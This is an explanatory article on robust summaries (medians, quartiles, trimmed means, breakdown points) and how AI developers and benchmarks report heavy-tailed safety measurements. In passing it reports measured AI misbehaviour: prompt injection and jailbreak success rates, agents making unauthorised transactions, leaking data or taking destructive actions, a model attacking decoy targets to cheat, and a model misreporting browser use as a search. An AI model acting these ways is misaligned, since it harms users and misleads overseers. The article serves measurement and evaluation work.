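# Medians, quartiles and trimmed means for heavy-tailed AI safety metrics

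## What are robust summaries and what were they designed for?

A summary statistic condenses a set of measurements into one or a few numbers. The most familiar are the mean, which measures the centre of the data, and the standard deviation, which measures their spread. Robust statistics studies how much such numbers change when the data depart slightly from the statistician's assumptions, and develops alternatives that change less, including the median, the quartiles and the trimmed mean. An estimator is a rule for calculating a number from data, and it is robust if that number changes little when a small share of the data takes arbitrary values.

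Some AI safety measurements are heavy-tailed. A developer might score a hundred thousand conversations for harmfulness and find nearly all of them close to zero and a handful very high. Those few scores can dominate the mean. A robust estimator reduces their influence, but statisticians built these estimators mainly for data in which the occasional extreme value is a mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point. In safety data, an extreme value may reflect the harm that the developer was looking for.

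### The basic summaries on one list of numbers

Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, works through ten numbers that textbooks had reprinted for decades as an example of normally distributed (bell-shaped) data. The numbers come from a 1905 trial by Cushny and Peebles, and each is the difference in hours of extra sleep between two sleeping drugs. In order of size, the lower five are 0.0, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3, and the upper five are 1.3, 1.4, 1.8, 2.4 and 4.6.

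The mean is the sum of the values divided by their number, 15.8/10 = 1.58. To get the standard deviation, we square each value's distance from the mean, add the squares, divide by one less than the number of values and take the square root, which gives 1.23. Squaring gives large distances more weight, so the single value 4.6 contributes 9.1 of the squares' total of 13.6. The mean deviation is the average of the distances without squaring, here 0.81.

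Most of the other summaries depend on the order of the values. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the data lies. The median is the quantile for one half, and with ten values it falls midway between the fifth and the sixth, at 1.3. The lower and upper quartiles are the quantiles for one quarter and three quarters. Here they are 1.0 and 1.8, calculated as the medians of the lower five and the upper five values. The five-number summary consists of the minimum, lower quartile, median, upper quartile and maximum, which here are 0.0, 1.0, 1.3, 1.8 and 4.6. The interquartile range is the distance between the quartiles, 0.8. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median of the values' distances from their median, which here is 0.4. For normal data the MAD is about two thirds of the standard deviation, so statisticians often multiply it by 1.4826 to put the two on the same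 scale.

A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. Dropping the lowest and highest of the ten values, 0.0 and 4.6, gives a 10% trimmed mean of 1.40, and dropping two at each end gives 1.33. Dropping a quarter at each end gives the interquartile mean. A winsorised mean instead replaces the extremes with the nearest remaining values, so 0.0 becomes 0.8, 4.6 becomes 2.4, and the average is 1.44. It is named after Charles Winsor, a colleague of the American statistician John Tukey. According to Tukey, quoted in *John Tukey and Robustness* (Kafadar, 2003), Winsor held that one cannot trust the size of a wild observation but should still pay attention to its direction.

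Tukey's fences lie 1.5 interquartile ranges beyond the quartiles. For this list they are 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2 and 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.0, so 4.6 falls outside. Their exact position depends on how the quartiles are computed. R's default rule interpolates between neighbouring values and gives quartiles of 1.05 and 1.7, which moves the fences to about 0.08 and 2.68 and puts 0.0 outside as well.

Suppose now that someone copying the data misplaces a decimal point and writes 46 for 4.6.

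| Summary | Original list | 4.6 becomes 46 | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.58 | 5.72 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.23 | 14.17 | 0 |
| Mean deviation | 0.81 | 8.06 | 0 |
| Maximum | 4.6 | 46 | 0 |
| 10% trimmed mean | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1/10 |
| 10% winsorised mean | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1/10 |
| 20% trimmed mean | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1/5 |
| Quartiles | 1.0 and 1.8 | 1.0 and 1.8 | 1/4 |
| Interquartile range | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1/4 |
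| Tukey's fences | −0.2 and 3.0 | −0.2 and 3.0 | 1/4 |
| Median | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1/2 |
| Median absolute deviation | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1/2 |

After the slip, the mean is larger than nine of the ten values. In the five-number summary, only the maximum changes. The summary is only partly robust, because the median and quartiles resist a single bad value, but one such value can move the minimum or maximum by any amount.

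Even without the copying error, the choice of estimator matters for these data, which generations of students saw used as an example of normally distributed data. Hampel gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.70 to 2.46 for the mean and 0.87 to 1.79 for the 20% trimmed mean. The interval for the mean is about twice as long because of one stray value among the ten.

### Breakdown point and influence function

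The last column of the table needs a definition. The breakdown point is the largest share of bad data that an estimator tolerates before those data can drive it to any value at all. For an estimator T and a sample of n values one can write it as

ε* = max { m/n : T stays bounded whatever values replace any m of the n observations },

and the figures in the table are the limits for large samples. For the mean the answer is 0, since one value, if large enough, will take the mean wherever one likes. For the median it is one half. Hampel (2001), in *Robust statistics*, calls the breakdown point often the first and most important number to look at, and gives one quarter for the interquartile range and one half for the MAD.

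A few more errors in the sleep data exceed some of the limits. If 2.4 also loses its decimal point and becomes 24, the 10% trimmed mean discards only the 46 at the upper end and jumps from 1.40 to 4.10, while the 20% trimmed mean stays at 1.33. A third such error, 18 for 1.8, raises the upper quartile from 1.8 to 18 but leaves the median at 1.3.

A high breakdown point says nothing about how an estimator behaves when little is wrong, and for that Hampel introduced the influence function in a 1968 thesis. It measures the effect of a very small amount of contamination, all of it placed at one point x:

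IF(x) = lim (ε → 0) [ T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F) ] / ε

Here F is the distribution of the data, δₓ is a distribution with all its mass at x, and ε is the share of contamination. If F has mean μ, the contaminated mean is (1 − ε)μ + εx. This differs from μ by ε(x − μ), and dividing by ε gives an influence of x − μ. The influence of a value on the mean therefore grows without limit as the value moves away from μ. Its influence on the standard deviation grows with the square of that distance. Its influence on the median is bounded because it depends only on which side of the median the value lies.

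A distant value has a constant, nonzero influence on a trimmed mean, even though the procedure discards it. Without 4.6, trimming one value at each end of the nine remaining sleep values gives an average of 1.26. With 4.6 included, the same trimming gives 1.40, and replacing 4.6 with 46 or 46 million still gives 1.40. The new value is trimmed, but 2.4, which was trimmed before, is now kept. *Robust Statistics*, a chapter of an online course book, is therefore wrong to give a curve that drops to zero outside the trimming limits. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey’s Contributions to Robust Statistics*, points out that Tukey had hoped to get this constant influence from winsorising. In safety data, one more extremely bad case shifts a trimmed mean slightly, by the same amount however bad it is.

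### The original problem: a few bad observations in a thousand

Robust estimators are less precise than the best estimator when nothing is wrong with the data. Statisticians measure this loss by efficiency, the ratio of the best estimator's sampling variance to that of the estimator in question. On exactly normal data, the median is 64% efficient compared with the mean, so it needs about 1.6 times as many observations for the same precision. Around 1920, the astronomer Arthur Eddington and the statistician Ronald Fisher disagreed about whether to measure spread by the mean deviation or the standard deviation. Eddington had found that the mean deviation worked better in practice. Fisher proved that on normal data it is only 88% efficient compared with the standard deviation, which seemed to settle the dispute.

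Tukey reopened the question in 1960, in a paper on sampling from contaminated distributions. The paper mixes two normal populations with the same mean, one three times as spread out as the other. A share ε of the observations comes from the wider population and the rest from the narrower one. Tukey asked how large ε must be before the mean deviation becomes a better measure of spread than the standard deviation. The printed answer was 0.018, but Kafadar notes that Huber later corrected it to 0.0018, or about two observations in a thousand.

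The figure is easy to check. In large samples the efficiency of the mean deviation relative to the standard deviation is

[ (3(1 + 80ε)/(1 + 8ε)² − 1) / 4 ] ÷ [ π(1 + 8ε)/(2(1 + 2ε)²) − 1 ],

where the first bracket is the squared relative error of the standard deviation and the second that of the mean deviation, both multiplied by the sample size. With ε = 0 the ratio is 0.876, which is Fisher's 88%. It passes 1 just below ε = 0.0018, which confirms the corrected figure, and reaches 1.44 when one observation in a hundred comes from the wide population.

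Such a small share of observations from the wide population has a large effect because the precision of the standard deviation depends on the fourth power of the distances from the mean. An observation from the wide population has on average 9 times the squared distance of an ordinary one and 81 times the fourth power. At ε = 0.0018, the variance of the mixture rises by about 1.4%, but its average fourth power rises by about 14%. These observations are also hard to notice, because about two thirds of them lie within three of the narrow population's standard deviations from the mean, where they look like ordinary ones. This was Tukey's main point, since he assumed that analysts would spot gross departures from normality and worried about the ones they would miss.

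The mean also loses efficiency, though less. Its efficiency falls to about 70%, by Hampel's figures, when a tenth of the data come from the wide population, while a mean with 6% trimmed from each end stays above about 95% for any contamination from zero to a tenth. Trimming is therefore worthwhile, since it gives up only a few per cent of efficiency on perfect data and avoids most of the loss on slightly contaminated data.

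In 1964 Peter Huber replaced Tukey's wide normal population with an arbitrary one, so that each observation is good with probability 1 − ε and can otherwise take any value. He then found the estimator with the best worst-case performance over all such mixtures with symmetric contamination. It is a compromise between the mean and the median that treats values near the centre as the mean does and gives every value beyond a certain distance the same limited influence. Hampel's 1968 thesis added the breakdown point and the influence function.

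In his 1973 survey, Hampel put the usual share of wrong values in real data at 5 to 10%, based on reports from engineering, seismology and medicine, where a spot check in one clinic had found 8 to 12%. The 2001 overview gives 1 to 10% for routine scientific data. All of these shares are far above 0.0018 (0.18%). However, they reflect errors of measuring and copying from an age of handwritten records, and the error rate of an automated grader that scores AI outputs has to be measured separately.

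Statisticians always disagreed about the right response. The British statistician George Box, who introduced the word "robust" to statistics in 1953, thought they should leave the data alone and build a model that allows for occasional wild values. Tukey preferred to weight or trim the observations. On the related question of breakdown points, Huber thought it was just as foolish to insist uncritically on a value near one half as to uncritically use a procedure with a value under 5%.

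### Resistance as a way to find the unusual values

Tukey's later work had a different aim from the efficiency calculations of 1960. *Exploratory Data Analysis* (1977) gives methods for looking at data before one has a model, most of them workable with pencil and paper. Tukey wanted summaries for this purpose to be "resistant", meaning that their values change little when a few data points change. Robustness in the strict sense concerns how an estimator behaves over repeated samples from a slightly altered population. By a theorem of Hampel's, the two properties are nearly equivalent in practice.

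Resistant summaries were meant to make exceptions easier to see. An analyst fits a summary to the bulk of the data and then studies what is left over, which works only if the exceptions have not pulled the fit towards themselves. A common rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. In the altered sleep data, the value 46 lies (46 − 5.72)/14.17 = 2.84 standard deviations out, so the rule does not flag it. No value, however extreme, would be flagged in a sample of ten, because moving an observation further out also inflates the standard deviation, and the observation can never lie more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean. With the median as centre and the rescaled MAD as the unit, 46 lies about 75 units out. Even the genuine 4.6 in the original list lies more than 5 units out.

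The fences serve the same purpose, and so does the boxplot, which draws the quartiles as a box and marks each value beyond the fences individually. Kafadar, in *Boxplots*, traces the usual form of the plot to the 1977 book, though similar displays had appeared two or three decades earlier. On exactly normal data, about 0.7% of values fall outside the fences, so a large sample will always contain some, and they are not necessarily errors. The online textbook chapter *Measures of Variability* describes the fences as marking observations for further inspection, and the rule does not call for deleting them.

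In the 2001 overview for surveyors, Hampel explained that inspection has to come first because some outliers are genuine and may be the most important observations in the sample. If a surveyed point suddenly appears to have moved, someone may have misread an instrument, or the ground may have shifted. According to Huber, Tukey advised routinely computing both classical and robust summaries and thinking hard whenever they differ by enough to matter.

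This advice is easy to forget when a report gives only the robust number. The procedure was to make a resistant fit and then examine the exceptions. Without the second step, the result describes only the bulk of the data.

Much of the early theory dealt with symmetric distributions, as did a large simulation study at Princeton in 1970–71 that compared more than sixty estimators of the centre. The mean, median and trimmed mean all estimate the same point on a symmetric distribution, so one can ask which gets closest. On a skewed distribution they estimate different points, so choosing between them also means choosing what to estimate. *Robust Statistics* gives an example with 24 measurements of copper in wholemeal flour, of which 22 are below 4, one is 5.28 and one is 28.95. The mean is 4.28 and the 10% trimmed mean is 3.2. If 28.95 is a laboratory error, 3.2 is the better figure. If it is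 a true reading, anyone who wants to know the total amount of copper in the flour needs the mean, because the trimmed mean describes a typical portion.

Hampel described this limit in 1973. Robust methods do not apply when the things measured really do vary a great deal and one wants their expected value. Hampel's example was a distribution of incomes, which is practically unbounded on one side. If one could neither find a suitable model for the distribution nor cut it off where the purpose permitted, Hampel saw no remedy except to take great care over the tail "and otherwise hope and pray".

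### Heavy tails and a running example

Incomes are a standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution, in which large values become rare more slowly than under any exponential law. Under an exponential law, adding a fixed amount to x always cuts the chance of exceeding x by the same factor. The simplest heavy tail is the power law, or Pareto distribution, where the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x^(−α), so x must be multiplied by a fixed amount to cut that chance by the same factor each time. The number α is called the tail exponent and its inverse, ξ = 1/α, the tail index. A heavier tail has a smaller α and a larger ξ.

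One such distribution will serve as the running example. Let X be the severity of a harmful event, in arbitrary units, with a minimum of 1 and

P(X > x) = x^(−1.5) for x ≥ 1.

If the chance that an event's severity exceeds x is x^(−1.5) for x of 1 or more, then α = 1.5 and ξ = 2/3. One event in a thousand exceeds a severity of 100, and one in a million exceeds 10,000. Under an exponential law with the same minimum and mean, the chance of exceeding 100 would be about 3 in 10²². Solving x^(−1.5) = 1 − p for x gives a lower quartile of 1.21, a median of 1.59 and an upper quartile of 2.52. The mean is α/(α − 1) = 3, which is above the upper quartile, and about 81% of events fall below it. The variance is infinite, as it is for any power law with α of 2 or less, so the sample standard deviation does not settle on a fixed value as the sample grows.

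The upper fence is 2.52 + 1.5 × 1.31 = 4.48, and 10.5% of events lie above it, compared with 0.35% for normal data. These events are all real, not contamination, and together they account for far more than a tenth of the total severity.

Some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the lognormal, are not power laws. A variable is lognormal if its logarithm follows a normal distribution. Its tail falls more slowly than any exponential but faster than any power, so no finite α describes it, and its tail index is 0, the same as for an exponential. Over a limited range, a lognormal tail can still look as heavy as a power law or heavier. For a lognormal with median 1 whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, the chance of exceeding 100 is about 1.1%, ten times that in the running example. Between 100 and 10,000, the chance falls by a factor of about 5,000, compared with 1,000 for the power law.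 The mean of this lognormal is 7.4, nearly double its upper quartile of 3.9, so an estimated tail index near 0 is no evidence that the mean is safe to use.

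## Which summaries do AI safety reports publish?

Most of the safety figures that AI developers publish are proportions. A developer runs a model on a set of test prompts, a grader (often another AI model) marks each response as acceptable or harmful, and the developer reports the share that was harmful or the share that was acceptable. System cards, the documents in which companies describe how they tested a new model, contain many of these rates.

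A proportion is a mean of zeros and ones, so it has some resistance to outliers. One response among n can change it by at most 1/n, so a single error can't distort it the way the misplaced decimal point did in the sleep data. But the grader has already discarded each response's severity by scoring it 0 or 1. A crude insult and a usable plan for an attack both count as 1 if both break the developer's policy.

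### Rates and repeated attempts

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several kinds of rates. For the main content-safety tests, it gives a safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within policy. OpenAI built these tests around conversations that its existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The rate is therefore useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often the deployed model causes harm.

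OpenAI reports the share of a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusal training) that are refused, with a 95% confidence interval. In a separate account of Astra's safeguards, it reports a refusal rate of 91.5% on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no interval. The usual approximate 95% interval for a proportion p from n independent prompts is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). At 91.5%, the margin would be 3.9 percentage points with 200 prompts and 1.2 with 2,000. The improvement over 59% would be clear with either margin, but a margin of 3.9 points could easily hide a difference between two models that both refuse more than 90%.

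A rate per attempt also understates what a persistent attacker can do. Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, tested Astra against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a file or web page to redirect an AI agent. On a benchmark of 1,810 attacks, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed, averaged over scenarios, was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

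If each attempt on a scenario succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

An average of 8.5% at k = 15 can come from very different patterns. If p is the same in every scenario, it must be 0.59%, and ten attempts would succeed about 5.8% of the time. If the attack always works in 8.5% of scenarios and never in the rest, a single attempt succeeds 8.5% of the time and more attempts don't raise that figure. OpenAI plots the chance for 1, 10 and 15 attempts, and how steeply it rises indicates which pattern is closer.

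OpenAI's test with multi-turn jailbreaks uses the complement of the same quantity. The attacker can adjust its strategy during the conversation, and the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the n attempts.

The unit of counting matters too. In simulated conversations about mental health and self-harm, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. Suppose a developer runs 100 conversations with 20 model messages each, and 20 of the 2,000 messages break the policy. The published figure would be 99% whether 20 conversations had one violation each or a single conversation had all 20.

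Splitting a rate by type of harm recovers some of the information about severity that a single rate omits. In simulated office work, without a policy telling the model when to ask for confirmation, the overall rate of misaligned outcomes was 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4% for Astra. The rates for the two models were 38.0% and 6.8% for unauthorised transactions, 14.1% and 4.3% for data leaks, and 2.9% and zero for destructive actions. With the confirmation policy, Astra's overall rate fell to 3.0%, but its rate of data leaks rose to 4.5%. These percentages are reported without uncertainty intervals, so readers cannot tell whether such small changes are noise.

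A confidence interval is at least as important when the observed rate is zero. OpenAI planted decoy targets around very difficult hacking exercises to see whether a model would cheat by attacking them. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none, but OpenAI cautions that this does not establish how Astra would behave elsewhere. Even for the same kind of exercise, zero failures in n independent trials give an upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate of about 3/n, or 1% after 300 trials.

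### Averages, worst cases and verdicts

Other figures are averages of graded scores. Astra scores 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 60.5. Both figures include a penalty for long answers. The higher average means better answers overall, but a hospital cannot work out from it how many of the answers were dangerous.

Anthropic uses an average to summarize its broadest alignment test, an automated behavioral audit in which one AI model probes another in simulated situations and a judge model scores the behavior. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) plots average scores on a scale from 1 to 10. By 2026, when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, the audit covered thousands of scenarios, and Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far.

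The more specific rates for the same model vary more. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. It scored slightly lower than its predecessor on election integrity, but the difference was within the margin of error. A model can have a good average over thousands of scenarios and still do poorly on one kind of request.

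Anthropic also says it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Opus 5.5. This describes the maximum severity found, which depends on how hard people searched, since further testing can raise it but never lower it.

For the most serious risks, developers often give a category instead of a number. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Two months earlier, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk of another model, Claude Fable 5, as very low. These labels rank the risks but don't measure the difference between "low" and "very low".

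Google also publishes verdicts in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which compares the model with critical capability levels, thresholds at which Google thinks a model could add to the risk of severe harm. The assessments cover cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For everyday content safety, the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) gives the change in percentage points relative to another model. A change is hard to interpret without a starting level, because a one-point fall halves a harm rate of 2% but hardly affects one of 40%.

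None of these figures is a median, a quartile or a trimmed mean.

### A review of 210 benchmarks

Public benchmarks, the standard test sets anyone can use to compare models, look much the same. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks that serve to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They classified each by the kind of risk it covers, how it quantifies that risk and how it connects its measurements to real-world outcomes.

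Of the 210, 170 test only for known risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks, and 166 (79%) use a pass/fail proportion as their main or only metric. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. The other 22 rely on the authors' judgment or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

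Yu and colleagues object to calling such proportions probabilities of unsafe behaviour. In safety engineering, a probability of failure accounts for the conditions of use, dependence between failures and uncertainty in the estimate. A benchmark proportion depends on which prompts were included and typically comes without a confidence interval. Yu and colleagues recommend calling it an observed frequency and combining it with an estimate of how common such prompts are in real use. If a model fails on 2% of the prompts in some class, and one request in a thousand belongs to that class, the implied harm rate is 20 in a million requests. On a platform where only one request in ten thousand does, the rate is 2 in a million. In their illustration, systems with similar benchmark scores also differ by an order of magnitude in implied risk.

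They also want benchmark designers to justify their severity scales and to state what the steps mean. An average of levels is meaningful only if the steps are equal. On a scale from 1 to 5 where each level represents ten times the harm of the one below, two responses at level 3 have the same average level as one response at level 1 and one at level 5. If level 1 counts as one unit of harm, the first pair does 200 units of harm and the second does 10,001.

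Besides resisting errors, the median and quartiles depend on the order of the values, so an analyst can report that the upper quartile is level 2 without deciding how much worse level 3 is. The minimum, the maximum and the share of responses at or above a given level don't require that decision either. OpenAI, for example, counts misalignment flags at severity 3 or above in a simulated deployment.

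More broadly, Yu and colleagues recommend measuring risk as severity multiplied by likelihood. In one illustration, they convert benchmark failure rates into expected losses and estimate an annual liability on the order of $10,000 for a medium-sized platform. This estimates the total expected harm, which a pass rate does not measure. But it again requires the mean of an open-ended quantity, which the pass/fail threshold had avoided. In the running example with α = 1.5, the one event in a thousand that exceeds a severity of 100 accounts for 10% of expected harm, and a test that found 500 harmful events would have a 61% chance of including none that severe. The recommendation is sound for anyone who needs the total, but the severity estimate will usually be much less certain than the failure rate it multiplies.

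### From violation rates to grades

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs computing benchmarks, condenses the rate further into one of five grades in its AILuminate benchmark. Version 1.0, from December 2024, covers twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation and self-harm. Automated evaluators mark each response as violating or not, and MLCommons compares the share of violations with that of a reference system based on two openly available models. A model with fewer than 0.1% violating responses earns "Excellent". Otherwise, it earns "Very Good" if its rate is less than half the reference rate, "Good" if it is between half and one and a half times that rate, "Fair" if it is up to three times and "Poor" if it is higher.

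Suppose the reference rate is 2%. A model with 0.9% violations is then "Very Good", while models with 1.1% and 2.9% are both "Good". On 12,000 prompts, the sampling margin around a rate of 1% is about 0.18 points, so chance could put either the 0.9% model or the 1.1% model on the other side of the boundary. The grades are easy for a buyer to read, and the top one has a fixed standard. The other four depend on how a model compares with the reference, so their meaning would change if MLCommons changed the reference system. Every violation counts once, so the overall grade doesn't reflect differences in severity within a category.

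### Two earlier alternatives

Researchers have tried summaries that look more closely at the distribution. Gehman and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, gave language models the openings of about 100,000 sentences from the web and used an automated classifier to score the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1. They sampled 25 continuations for each prompt, took the highest score and averaged these maxima over the prompts. They called the result expected maximum toxicity:

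(1/N) Σᵢ max(sᵢ₁, …, sᵢ,₂₅),

where sᵢⱼ is the score of continuation j for prompt i and N is the number of prompts.

If 24 continuations score 0.05 and one scores 0.9, the median is 0.05, the mean 0.084 and the maximum 0.9. The maximum therefore reflects rare bad outputs that an average over all continuations would dilute. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the expected maximum was about 0.5 even on prompts that were not themselves toxic. However, the expected maximum rises with the number of samples, so values for 25 and 100 continuations are not comparable, and a single classifier error can set the score for a prompt. Gehman and colleagues also reported how often at least one of the 25 continuations reached a score of 0.5. The attempt-based rates in OpenAI's card are this second kind of measure.

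*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean for comparing reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error and are often tested on a collection of video games. The usual practice was to run each algorithm a few times per game and publish a mean or median over games. A few games with enormous scores can dominate the mean, while the median does not change even if the algorithm scores zero on nearly half the games. The paper recommends pooling the runs from all games before taking the interquartile mean.

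Suppose an algorithm scores 0 on 12 of 26 games and 1 on the other 14. The median is 1, the mean 0.54 and the interquartile mean 0.58, so the failures lower the interquartile mean but not the median. With only six zeros, the interquartile mean would also be 1. Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting it alongside confidence intervals and performance profiles, which plot the share of runs above each possible score. For harm scores, such a profile would give the exceedance probability at every threshold, whereas the interquartile mean would drop the quarter of cases with the most harm.

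The table sets the main metrics beside the questions they answer.

| Metric | Statistic published | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: difficult conversations | Share of safe completions | How often does the model stay within policy on prompts chosen to be hard? |
| OpenAI: fixed jailbreaks | Share refused, with 95% interval | How well does the model resist a known set of attacks? |
| OpenAI: multi-turn jailbreaks | Share of cases with no failure in n attempts | How often does the model withstand a persistent attacker? |
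| OpenAI: Gray Swan prompt injection | Chance of at least one success in 1, 10 or 15 attempts, averaged over scenarios | How much does an attacker gain by trying again? |
| OpenAI: mental-health conversations | Share of compliant messages | How often is a single message acceptable? |
| OpenAI: simulated office work | Misaligned-outcome rate, overall and by type | How often does an agent do unintended harm, and of what kind? |
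| OpenAI: HealthBench Professional | Average score, adjusted for length | How good are the answers overall? |
| Anthropic: behavioral audit | Judge scores over thousands of scenarios, plotted as averages for Opus 4.5 | How does the model behave across many situations? |
| Anthropic: jailbreak severity | Whether testers found a critical case | How bad is the worst jailbreak found so far? |
| Anthropic: catastrophic misalignment | Category, such as "low" | How serious does the developer judge the risk to be? |
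| Google: content safety | Change in percentage points | Is the model better or worse than another one? |
| Google: dangerous capabilities | Assessment against a threshold | Has the model reached a level that calls for more protection? |
| AILuminate | Grade, mostly relative to a reference | How does the violation rate compare with that of accessible models? |
| *RealToxicityPrompts* | Average over prompts of the highest of 25 scores | How bad is the worst of 25 outputs for a typical prompt? |
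| Reinforcement-learning scores | Interquartile mean | How well does an algorithm do in the middle half of its runs? |

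## Are safety measurements of deployed models heavy-tailed?

The harm rates and scores that developers publish are not heavy-tailed in the strict sense, though some of the quantities behind them may be. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the largest values can keep growing far beyond the typical ones. This is impossible for yes/no outcomes and scores between 0 and 1, which have a fixed maximum, but possible for losses, numbers of people affected and numbers of tokens consumed (the word fragments that language models read and write). All of these data can look alike on a chart, with most values near zero and a few far away, but they cause different problems for an analyst.

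### Yes/no events

Data on harm rates for frontier models in ordinary use are scarce. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives some rates for OpenAI's models, based on de-identified ChatGPT conversations that a grader model checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Per 100,000 messages from GPT-5.4, the grader found 3.7 violations on self-harm, 4.6 on extremism and 110.2 on sexual content.

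A harm rate p is an average of zeros and ones whose variance is p(1 − p), which never exceeds 1/4. At 3.7 per 100,000, the standard deviation is about 0.006, some 160 times the mean. Even with this large relative spread, no single message can dominate the total, because every harmful message counts as 1. If messages are independent, the number of harmful ones in a large sample nearly follows a Poisson distribution, whose tail falls faster than an exponential.

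Harmful cases are rare in such data, which makes their rates hard to estimate. The relative standard error of a small rate is about one over the square root of the number of cases found. The GPT-5.4 sample had about 700,000 messages, so a rate of 3.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about 26 cases and a relative error of 20%. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

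Independence is the weaker assumption. For the typical category, Williams and colleagues found that harm rates varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, possibly because OpenAI adjusted system prompts. They also forecast each rate before release by having the new model answer real conversations from its predecessor's deployment. For "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages and later observed 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the live product. One change to the product can multiply the rate for everyone at once, so a daily count of harmful messages can vary much more than the Poisson distribution implies.

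### Query risk is bounded but very uneven

A harm rate is an average over prompts, and some prompts are far riskier than others. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured query risk, the probability that a given prompt produces a harmful output when sampled repeatedly. It tested five small open-weight models on 313 harmful requests from the public StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak wording.

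The model first gave one "greedy" answer to each request, always picking the most probable next token, and then 10,000 randomly sampled answers. A judge model scored each one from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
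| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is roughly the share of requests with a query risk above one in 10,000. By the formula for repeated attempts, a request with exactly that risk has a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful answer in 10,000, while a request with a risk of one in a million has a 1% chance. If each of the requests counted in the 74.0% had produced exactly one harmful answer, the harm rate over all answers would be only 0.0074%. The increase from 1.6% in the greedy test to 74.0% therefore does not mean that the model is 46 times as harmful as that test suggested.

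More sampling also changed the ranking of the models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave five harmful greedy answers but ended ten percentage points apart. Angell and colleagues report that Llama starts out with harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, and that the order changes after 1,000 samples per request. Which model looks safer therefore depends on how many times a user is likely to try a request.

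Errors by the judge also matter more when there are 10,000 answers to check. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would, by itself, make 63% of perfectly safe requests appear to have a harmful answer. If the judge erred equally often on every model, its false-alarm rate could be at most about 2 in 100,000, since a higher rate would have flagged more than the 17.9% of requests flagged for Olmo-3-7B. Errors at that rate could explain all of Olmo's figure and much of the 27.1% for Phi-4, but not most of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

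Because 10,000 answers per request are expensive, Angell and colleagues developed a cheaper estimate based on importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations to weaken its tendency to refuse. They then draw k answers from this version and calculate

estimated query risk = (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/r(xᵢ),

where h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, and p(xᵢ) and r(xᵢ) are the probabilities of that answer under the original and the unsafe model. A harmful answer that the unsafe model gives a thousand times as often counts as one thousandth. The estimates mostly agree with those from direct sampling but need 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 can be enough for a query risk around one in 10,000. Much smaller estimates are harder to trust because 10,000 direct samples cannot check them.

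The more efficient method made it practical to test rewording. Grok-3 wrote 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests. The paraphrases were not designed to get around the models' safeguards, but they often shifted the query risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated risk was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ in the original wording and 0.28 in the riskiest paraphrase. Even if the other 24 paraphrases carried no risk, the average over all 25 would be about 0.011, or 86,000 times the risk of the original.

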